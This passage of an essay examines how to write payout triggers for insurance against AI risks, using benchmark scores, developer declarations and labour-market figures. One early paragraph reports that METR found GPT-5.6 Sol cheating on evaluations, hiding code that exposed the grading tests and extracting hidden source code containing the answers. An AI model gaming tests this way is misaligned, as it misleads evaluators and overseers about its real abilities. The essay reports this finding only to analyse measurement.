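where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so if b is 1 it is only a quarter as long.

The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate can decide whether a policy pays out. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. A trigger set at 12 hours would have fired if it used the 50% horizon, but not if it used the 80% horizon.

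Cheating makes a bigger difference still. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In some tasks the model hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to judge its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked out the horizon in three ways:

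| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Does not fire |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Fires |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this is the wrong choice for some contracts. A buyer worried about cyberattacks might reasonably want cheating to count as success, because a model that finds and exploits a flaw in the test software has shown the skill the buyer fears. A buyer insuring against the loss of programming jobs would prefer METR's rule, because an employer would not replace an engineer with software that only appears to finish the work.

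Whether the trigger fires also depends on which end of the confidence intervals the contract uses. Under both of the first two treatments, it would fire if the contract used the upper end but not if it used the lower end.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond its best competitors. A calculation agent couldn't make that judgment, because its job is to apply the clause. A clause that let it weigh all the evidence would turn the parametric trigger into an expert assessment.

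Part of the problem is that few tasks are long enough to be informative. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, it raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31. Discarding the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated left no data for that model on several of the informative long tasks.

A more basic flaw of a 24-hour threshold is that no test result could have reliably shown whether a model had crossed it. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. A threshold has to lie well inside the range that the test can measure, even though the most dangerous abilities may lie outside it.

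A time-horizon trigger also depends on the curve used to calculate the horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and his estimates predicted results better. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A contract that paid the same instalment each time the horizon grew by a given multiple would pay equally for very different advances. If the contract does not name the curve, the losing side can dispute the result by recalculating the horizon with a different one.

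### A trigger at 80% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On one day in September 2026, the test's maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another. A trigger set at 80% would have fired only on the second score.

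The set-ups differ in the harness, the software that feeds information to a model and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage which information the model retains during a long task. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the like-for-like basis for comparing models.

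For insurance, the higher figure may be the more relevant one. A common harness is fair for ranking models, but an attacker would use whatever software gets the most out of the model. A contract that covers misuse should therefore use the best score from any permitted harness. Such a trigger can fire without any new model, because somebody has written better software for an old one. The parties should decide beforehand whether to cover that case, since the increase in danger is real but harder to foresee than a product launch.

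Developers' published figures often combine improvements to the model with improvements to the harness. OpenAI reports on its launch page for Astra that the model completes tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure reflects both a more efficient model and an update to OpenAI's own harness. Both changes would raise the score on a test with a time limit.

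Scores can also approach a distant threshold very quickly. ARC Prize's best result for a frontier model was about 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. Parties who agreed on an 80% threshold in the spring would probably have considered it remote, but by September they would have been in a dispute over harnesses.

Even an undisputed score of 99.9% would be weak evidence about the chance of a cyberattack. The test measures whether a model can learn the rules of new puzzles, and nobody has established how closely that ability is related to any loss an insurer would cover.

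### Tests that change or run out during the contract

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A hypothetical three-year bond issued at the set's launch in July 2025 would pay when a model solved 45 of the problems. The best score at the time was about 5%, so the threshold would have seemed far off.

In June 2026, Epoch issued a corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The new Tier 4 had 43 problems, so no model could have solved 45. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it and then solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models, almost two years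 before the bond's term would have ended.

Writing the threshold as a percentage would have avoided the impossible number, but one flawed problem could still decide the payout. With 43 problems, each is worth about 2.3 percentage points, and a 90% threshold requires 39 correct answers.

A test result may be corrected after it has triggered a payment, which leaves open what should happen to that payment. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, as Aigazine reported. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. *When AI builds itself* later put the same model's time horizon at about 12 hours. A trigger set at 14 hours would have fired in February, even though the model never reached that threshold according to the corrected figures.

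A health agency that has spent a payout on vaccines cannot return it, so a waiting period, perhaps 60 days, before the reading becomes final would work better than letting the seller reclaim the money. That would have been long enough to catch the February error, but it would slow payment, and speed is part of what makes parametric cover attractive. A premium surcharge can take effect immediately because the seller can refund an overpayment.

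METR updated its test again on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The longer tasks may make a 24-hour threshold measurable. But the same model could get a different horizon on the new tasks than on the old ones, so a contract can't simply switch to "the current version". The tester would first have to run several models on both versions and work out which new horizon corresponds to the old threshold.

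A measure without a top score might last longer. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing it but points out that scores from different developers are hard to compare. One reason is that models split text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. If a model gives a passage of N tokens an overall probability Q, its perplexity is

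Q^(−1/N).

Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 10^(−100), so they predict it equally well. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are 10 and about 18. A contract would have to convert both perplexities to a common unit, such as prediction error per character.

Perplexity also doesn't capture gains from the training that turns a text predictor into a useful agent. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A bond's perplexity trigger would not have fired while AI systems went from answering questions to doing hours of engineering work.

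### Which models count, and who reads the score

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, but METR publishes time horizons only for public models. A trigger based on METR's tracker would therefore fire late, perhaps by months, if the danger came from an unreleased model.

Whether a trigger counts unreleased models can determine whether it fires. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and found that, on Anthropic's own capability index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7. METR attributed the difference to having included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A trigger set at 1.8 would therefore have fired only if it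 counted unreleased models.

METR has limited capacity and does not promise to test every model. After its update of 8 May 2026, its list still had no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. If METR skips the first model to cross a threshold, the buyer gets nothing. The contract would have to provide funding for tests of every model on an agreed list and set a deadline for each result. Even then, METR needs at least one or two weeks for each model, and it added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had unveiled it. If that model had crossed the threshold, payment on a bond that expired on 30 April would depend on whether the contract used the date of the model's first appearance, the end of testing or the publication of the result.

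The tester also needs rights that METR does not now have. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR saw far more at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that outside testers get access only at the companies' discretion.

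METR's figures may still be right, but investors would be staking $100 million on a reading that the developer could prevent by withholding access. A developer that sponsors a bond or wants a licence could accept a binding duty to give the tester access to its models. The tester would need an unconditional right to publish the number. It would not have to publish the evidence, which is what Anthropic objected to.

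### Test scores and real work

A trigger can follow every rule about versions and harnesses and still measure the wrong thing. Naam compares test results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the systems could handle tasks of around nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, the latter after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths he estimates from general capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI.

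Part of that gap arises because METR compares models with people who are skilled but new to each task. A specialist who already knows the project might need only a tenth of the time. Real work is also messier than an automatically marked test. Hong (2026) found the same pattern in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

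These results suggest that a trigger based on test scores would fire too early in a contract against unemployment. An employer cannot replace a researcher with a system that passes day-long tests but fails at a quarter of an hour of her actual work. The gap between test results and real-world performance may well be smaller for cyberattacks. A break-in clearly succeeds or fails, so an AI system can check its own progress and try again, much as it does on a test. An attacker also needs only one success among many attempts, whereas an employer needs reliability. A test of attacks on realistic simulated networks would therefore suit a cyber contract better than a general measure such as the time horizon or ARC-AGI-3, but it would be a poor basis for a contract against job losses.

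### Developers' own declarations

Some developers announce when their models reach a danger level the developers have defined. A contract could use the announcement as its trigger and leave the testing to the developer. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which none of its earlier models had reached. In November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating. It also placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the lower "High" level for AI self-improvement, which none of its previously released models had met, according to the OpenAI assessment quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

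A developer's declaration has advantages over test scores. The developer can examine unreleased models, remove their safeguards for testing, and combine many results in one judgement, so a single broken test matters less. The declaration is public and has a date. It is also embarrassing for the developer, which makes it fairly believable as long as no money depends on it.

The trigger date is open to dispute. On 7 August, more than three weeks before the formal designation, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). If a contract expired on 31 August, the buyer would argue that this statement was enough, and the seller would reply that OpenAI had not yet declared that Astra had reached that level. The clause should quote the exact designation that counts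 and name the edition of the company's framework that defines it, because the developer can change its definitions.

Anthropic's case shows why "the developer declares that the threshold has been crossed" and "the threshold has been crossed" are different triggers. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. Naam, writing in the same month, describes Anthropic as saying that it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, but anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace was plausible, so the evidence fits both accounts. Anthropic would decide whether the trigger had been met if the contract required a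 declaration, but without that requirement the parties could dispute it.

Thresholds that experts write for policy debates are even harder to use in a contract. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action." Its threshold for the automation of AI research is met when giving up AI agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The definition is clear, but no laboratory will carry out either experiment.

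They do suggest indicators that a laboratory could track, including how much code its agents write and how helpful its technical staff find them. Such indicators can disagree widely. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR's own figure of 1.9 measures how fast the models improve rather than how fast individuals work, and a large gain in one may not produce an equal gain in the other.

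A developer's declaration is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a reason to pay out $100 million, particularly if the developer gains or loses by making it. When a developer declares that a model has reached the agreed level, the contract could raise the premium from the next quarter and give the tester 30 days to test the relevant ability independently. The contract should also let the seller order that test without a declaration, so that a developer cannot delay it by saying nothing.

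## Writing a trigger on unemployment and other labour-market figures

Labour-market figures track the loss more closely than a test score does, because they record what has already happened to workers. Governments publish them every month, and no AI developer can shift them by retraining a model. The best known, the US unemployment rate, was 4.0% in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026).

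A contract that paid on that rate could still pay out if a recession unrelated to AI pushed unemployment over the threshold. It could also fail to pay when AI cost millions of people their jobs or wages, because the rate might barely move.

### Hanson's insurance against losing most jobs

The economist Robin Hanson has long urged workers to insure themselves against the sudden automation of most jobs. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he gives an example of a trigger that fires if, by a set date, labour-force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) falls from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years.

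His scheme needs no insurance company. Somebody takes units of a diversified investment, such as global funds of shares, bonds and property, and splits each unit into a worker's claim and an investor's claim. The worker's claim turns into the whole unit if the event happens by the date. The investor's claim turns into the whole unit if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so their prices have to add up to the price of the unit:

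p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E),

where A is the unit and E is the event.

Suppose a unit of the fund costs $100, and a worker pays $5 for one claim on it while an investor pays $95 for the other. If the date passes without the event, the investor gets a full unit for $95 and earns about 5% more than an ordinary holder of the fund. If the event happens before then, the worker gets the unit and can sell it to live on. Neither side can default, because the unit already backs both claims, much as collateral backs a catastrophe bond. As the date approaches, workers switch to claims with a later date.

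The worker could also sell the claim before the trigger fires. If many jobs have gone and investors put the chance of the event at 40%, someone laid off early might get around $40 for it. This softens the effect of such an extreme threshold, but only while the event still looks likely. If participation settled at 20%, the claims would expire worthless even though about two-thirds of today's labour force would have gone.

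Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year, but that premium covers only one year's wage. A 40-year-old who never worked again would need about $470,000 up front to replace $30,000 a year for 25 years, if savings earn 4%. Insuring that amount against the same risk would cost about $4,700 a year, nearly a sixth of the wage. The market price might be lower if owners of AI shares, who could profit from the same event, bought the investors' claims.

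He also suggests reading the price of the worker's claim, as a share of the whole unit's price, as a public forecast of when robots will take most jobs. This share would probably overstate the probability. If the event had a 5% chance of happening and would triple the value of the funds, investors indifferent to risk would price the worker's claim at almost 14% of the unit.

The example trigger would work better if it used the share of adults who have a job instead of the participation rate. Participation includes people who are looking for work, so it would stay at November's 61.8% if AI took every job and everyone kept applying for new ones. The trigger would also miss a slow decline. If participation fell evenly from 62% to 10% over thirty years, the drop from 35% to 10% would take more than fourteen years, too long for the trigger to fire.

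Hanson says he has yet to persuade anyone worried about AI to pursue the plan, and that regulations may prevent firms from selling such claims to workers. He proposes that technology companies buy the claims for their employees. One objection is that insured people would still have to live in a society wrecked by mass unemployment. Hanson replies that the more people have insurance, the less damage there will be.

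### Displacement insurance, inequality insurance and a conditional tax

Most other proposals rely on the state, although one start-up has announced a policy for individual workers, SingularityShield.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) calls for a compulsory scheme to support and retrain workers displaced by AI. Freelancers and gig workers would have to join, and companies that use more AI would pay higher contributions. The scheme is close to indemnity cover, because someone has to decide whether AI caused each claimant's job loss.

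*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) combines two programmes to prepare for different futures. Workers displaced by AI would get longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A tax on the digital sector would also fund a small cash payment to everyone, and the government could increase the payment if jobs became scarce across the economy. A labour-market trigger would suit the second programme well because everyone gets the payment, so nobody has to prove why they are out of work.

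The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against any scheme specific to AI, because nobody knows which workers will need help. It recommends repairing ordinary unemployment insurance, which pays whatever the cause. As an example, it notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists, but the profession has thrived, and subsidies for displaced radiologists would have been wasted. One reader objected that unemployment insurance lasts only about half a year and pays nothing to a student who has never had a job. The lack of cover for first-time job seekers matters a good deal if AI mainly reduces hiring.

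Wages could also stagnate while company profits soared, with little change in unemployment. An opinion article in Gulf Times proposes "inequality insurance" for this case. The government would set taxes on the richest 1% each year so that their share of after-tax income never rose above its current level. The article concedes that the scheme would break down in the worst case. If the top 1% went from earning 20% of pre-tax income to earning all of it, an 80% tax would only restore the old pre-tax split, and the government would need more to fund itself. The article accepts partial cover, which it compares to a deductible.

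Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, offers the most fully specified trigger. Congress would pass a tax on company shares now, but the tax would start only if a "Job Disruption Index" stayed above 37 for six months in a row. It would stop once the index fell to a lower threshold, perhaps 33. The index is

J = (100 − E) + (U6 − U3) + 2(π − w) × E/100.

Here E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, and U3 is the official unemployment rate. U6 is a broader rate that also counts people who want a job but have recently stopped looking, and part-timers who want full-time work. Inflation is π, and wage growth is w. Mills gives ordinary values of 80 for E, 4 for U3, 7 for U6 and −1 for π − w. These produce an index of 21.4, although he uses 22 as the baseline. He estimates that the index peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis and came close to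 30 in the pandemic, so neither would have started the tax.

The tax rate would rise with the index. At an index value of 37, companies would hand over 0.15% of their shares each quarter, or the equivalent in cash, and the rate could never exceed 0.49%. Unlike a catastrophe bond, this scheme doesn't require anyone to set money aside in advance, but it depends on a future Congress being willing to honor it.

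The index combines several kinds of harm, so low readings on some can hide a high reading on another. Suppose AI destroys jobs, but the remaining workers' pay keeps beating inflation by one point and the gap between U6 and U3 stays at three. The share of people with a job would have to fall from 80% to below 65%, a loss of almost one in five of these jobs, before the tax could start. Now suppose an ordinary but severe recession cuts the share to 75%, widens the gap between U6 and U3 to seven points, and leaves wage growth 3.5 points behind inflation. The index would reach 37.25, and six months at that level would start the tax even if AI had contributed nothing.

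### Level, change and duration

A labour-market trigger can depend on how high a figure is, how fast it has moved, or how long it has stayed there. A level trigger might fire when unemployment reaches 6.5%. A change trigger might fire when the rate has risen by half a point within a year, and a duration trigger when it has been at 6.5% or more for six months. They behave very differently on the same path:

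| What happens | Level | Change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment jumps from 4% to 12% and returns to 5% within four months | Fires | Fires | Does not fire |
| It rises by 0.4 points a year for ten years, from 4% to 8% | Fires in the seventh year | Never fires | Fires about six months after the level trigger |
| It rises from 4.0% to 4.6% in a year, then falls back | Does not fire | Fires | Does not fire |
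| It stays at 4% while laid-off workers give up looking for jobs | Does not fire | Does not fire | Does not fire |

The ten-year rise is the most worrying case for AI. Unemployment doubles but never rises enough in a single year to fire a change trigger. A level trigger fires, but long after a typical three-year bond has expired. AI may well affect jobs this slowly. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture found that AI could already automate or assist 41% of work tasks. But firms are not rushing to use it, and only about a third of their experiments succeed.

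### Why extended benefits switch off while unemployment is high

The United States already runs a payment scheme with a combined level and change trigger. Unemployment insurance typically lasts up to 26 weeks, and the *Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970* (1970) provides for extra weeks in states with high unemployment. Under an optional rule that states have been able to adopt since 1993, the extra weeks start when both of these conditions hold:

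- the state's average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 6.5%;
- that average is at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the two previous years.

Workers can then claim up to 13 more weeks of benefits, or 20 if the rate is at least 8%. The programme ends when either condition fails, but it must run for at least 13 weeks.

In October 2020 California passed both tests easily. Its rate was 11.9%, which was 305% of the figure a year earlier and 283% of the figure two years earlier, according to the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-41* (2020). The trouble starts when unemployment rises and then stays high. Suppose a state has had 4% unemployment for years, and the rate then jumps to 9% and remains there:

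| Year | Rate | As a share of the rate one year earlier | As a share of the rate two years earlier | Extended benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 100% | 100% | Off |
| 2 | 9% | 225% | 225% | On |
| 3 | 9% | 100% | 225% | On |
| 4 | 9% | 100% | 100% | Off |

By the fourth year unemployment is no lower, but the comparison years are now just as bad, so it would have to climb to 9.9% to keep the benefits going. States ran into this problem after the financial crisis. Congress temporarily let them compare with a third earlier year, but by the end of 2011 that was no longer enough for many of them. George Wentworth of the National Employment Law Project told The Christian Science Monitor (*Unemployment benefits 101*) that those states would need a fourth.

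A moving baseline suits a recession programme because recessions end, but it works very poorly for permanent job loss, which would eventually become part of the baseline. An AI contract should use a fixed baseline from before the risk began, such as the average for 2025 and 2026, and payments should end when they reach the limit or the term expires.

The older test, which applies in every state, has another defect: it uses the share of insured workers claiming regular benefits, so people who are out of work long enough to move on to extended benefits drop out of the measure. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) found that this had ended extended benefits in 33 states and territories since the autumn of 2020. In Minnesota the official measure fell to 4.80%, just under the 5% threshold, when a measure that included people on extended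 benefits would have been 7.41%. More than 25,000 people there were claiming the extra weeks when the programme ended.

The payments themselves helped to switch off the trigger. An AI contract could repeat the mistake if, for example, it paid laid-off workers to go back to college. Full-time students who are not looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate would fall as workers enrolled, and the payments might stop before anyone had found a job.

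The choice of test can matter as much as the state of the economy. In the same October 2020 notice, Alabama's unemployment rate was 6.7%, more than double the rate a year earlier, which would have satisfied both conditions of the optional rule. But the state's extended benefits had ended on 26 September because only 2.64% of its insured workers were still claiming regular benefits.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* proposes ending extra benefits only if unemployment falls and the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job also rises, by 0.2 points over three months in the lowest tier. This is a sensible remedy because payments would no longer end when unemployment fell because people had given up looking for work.

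### The Sahm rule's signal in 2024

The economist Claudia Sahm devised a well-known change trigger to detect recessions. It fires when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous twelve months. The rule had an excellent record until the jobs report for July 2024 triggered it and no recession followed.

Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, reported that Sahm doubted her own rule that day and said she was not concerned that the country was already in a recession. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* noted that output had grown at rates of 1.4% and 2.8% in the first two quarters of the year. It also noted that the rule rests on a pattern in a small number of past recessions, with no theoretical reason for it to continue. No recession followed. A common explanation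 is that immigration had increased the number of people looking for work, so the unemployment rate could rise without a collapse in hiring.

The signal would have triggered a false payout if the contract insured against recession, but a correct one if it insured against higher unemployment. This matters for AI cover because the same half-point rise in unemployment can come from firms cutting jobs or from more people looking for work.

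Whether the rule had fired depended on the arithmetic. The economics blog Econbrowser (2024) reported a reading of 0.50 points, exactly on the threshold, but 0.49 when calculating to two decimal places. If a $100 million payout had depended on the reading, the parties could have ended up in court over that difference. A contract has to specify the number of decimal places and whether the calculation agent rounds them.

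### What the unemployment rate leaves out

Official unemployment includes only people who have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it recently. In November 2026 that was about 6.9 million people in a labour force of 170.5 million. Suppose AI put another 10 million out of work. The rate would rise to 9.9% if they all kept looking, but only to 4.3% if they all stopped, and a trigger at 6.5% would then not fire.

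A milder version of this is already visible. The unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026), while the labour force shrank by about a million people. Economists point to retirement and tighter immigration, so AI is not the obvious cause. The number of people who had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs also fell, to 328,000 in November.

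The unemployment rate can also stay below the threshold even if everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work. In one scenario by the economists Doug Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time, according to Harvard Gazette. Adding 3 million people to November's unemployed would raise the rate to only 5.8%, so a contract with a 6.5% trigger would pay nothing. Yet this shock would be larger than the one from Chinese imports, which eliminated an estimated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs in total between 2000 and 2007 and devastated many manufacturing towns.

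Employment figures also don't measure pay cuts. A translator who keeps her job at half the pay still counts as employed. The parties could add a wage trigger, but average pay can rise when lower-paid workers lose their jobs. If a firm with five junior staff on $40,000 and five senior staff on $100,000 replaces two of the juniors with software, its average pay rises from $70,000 to $77,500 although nobody has had a raise. To avoid this, the contract would have to track the pay of the same people over time, and the wage trigger would then leave out those who had lost their jobs.

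For a broad contract, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is probably the best single figure. It falls whether laid-off workers look for new jobs or give up, and retirement and college affect it much less than labour-force participation. It would still miss lower wages, and it excludes the youngest workers, whom AI may affect first.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment is for people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of people up to June 2026 from ADP, which processes pay for about one in six American workers. The paper rated occupations by how exposed they are to AI, partly from data on what people use AI models for, and compared employment in more and less exposed occupations for workers of different ages.

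They found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, compared with a gap of 13% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay had hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

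According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026), young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest. The 19% in the title is the gap between the two groups, since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared.

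Other economists have offered different explanations since the first version appeared in August 2025. Fortune (2026) lists higher interest rates, excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and remote work. The remote-work explanation is plausible because many exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, are easy to do from home. Employers may hesitate to hire beginners they can't train in person, which would reduce young people's employment in these occupations even if AI had no effect.

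Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, and when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The pandemic is not an obvious explanation either. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) reports that young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, then fell below it. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, adds that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain.

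The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal, and they give several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends had begun to diverge before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The Argument also questions the timing, because the decline began as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when companies had little idea how to use it. That is a good objection to blaming AI for the first year or so of the decline, but it is less persuasive for the widening from 13% to 19%, which came as companies adopted much more capable systems and well after interest rates had peaked.

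AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but nobody can yet say how much. The contract would cover that unknown share, so knowing that AI probably contributed isn't enough to start negotiating, though it might be in other lines of insurance.

### Deciding whether AI caused the losses

A contract could require that AI caused the job losses, but the evidence would be poor. Harvard Gazette notes that the layoffs companies attribute to AI have increased this year, and that critics dismiss some of these announcements as "AI-washing". A company may prefer telling investors that it is automating to admitting that its sales are weak. If a scheme charged employers more for using AI, the bias would reverse, because they would have a reason to blame something else. And if the damage comes mainly through reduced hiring, there is often no announcement, and a firm that never advertises a junior post leaves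 no record of why.

Dropping the requirement that AI caused the job losses makes payment simpler and turns the contract into recession insurance. Workers might like that, because they need income whatever the reason they lost their jobs. But the seller would have to charge for the risk that an ordinary recession reaches the threshold, so the same premium would buy less cover against AI. A threshold beyond anything in recent recessions, like the one Mills proposes, keeps the price down but misses smaller losses that are still serious.

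The long history of unemployment figures shows how often recessions push the rate past a given level, but it contains no episode of mass automation by AI, so it is less useful to the seller than it appears. Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on the labour market so far have very little predictive power for its effects in five, ten or fifteen years.

A contract could instead use a comparison like the Stanford one, and pay when employment of young workers in exposed occupations falls a set percentage behind that of their peers in other occupations. If a recession cuts employment by 10% in both groups, the gap stays the same and the trigger does not fire. This is the most promising way to separate the effects of AI from those of the business cycle without a ruling on each job. It fails when something other than AI hits the exposed occupations harder, as higher interest rates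 may have done to technology firms. It can also fire without any job losses, because if exposed employment stayed flat while other employment grew by 25%, exposed employment would fall 20% relative to the rest.

As with a capability test, the parties would have to fix one version of the measure, including the list of exposed occupations. ADP is a private company, so they would also need its agreement to keep supplying the data. The contract would need a rule for what happens when large customers join or leave ADP, because its customers are not a random sample of employers.

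### Revised, imprecise and missing figures

Statistical agencies publish their first estimates quickly and correct them later. The US jobs report of 4 December 2026 removed 78,000 jobs from the estimates for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). September's gain went from 60,000 to 3,000, and October's from 165,000 to 144,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the report, had received more replies from employers and recalculated its seasonal adjustments. A trigger that fired when monthly job growth fell below 50,000 would have fired on the revised September figure but not on the one available a month earlier.

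Labour-market figures can be revised after they are first published, so the contract has to name the version that counts. A scheme that pays in monthly instalments can start on the first estimate and adjust later payments when the revision arrives. A single large payment needs a waiting period, as it does when the trigger uses test scores.

The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households, which has its own margin of error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that, in September 2025, the rate had to change by 0.21 percentage points before the agency could be 90% confident that it had really moved. The fall from 4.1% to 4.0% in November 2026 is well within a margin of that size. A trigger that depends on a difference of a tenth of a point would sometimes pay out only because of which households were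 sampled. Averaging the rate over three months reduces this risk, as does a payout that increases gradually with the rate.

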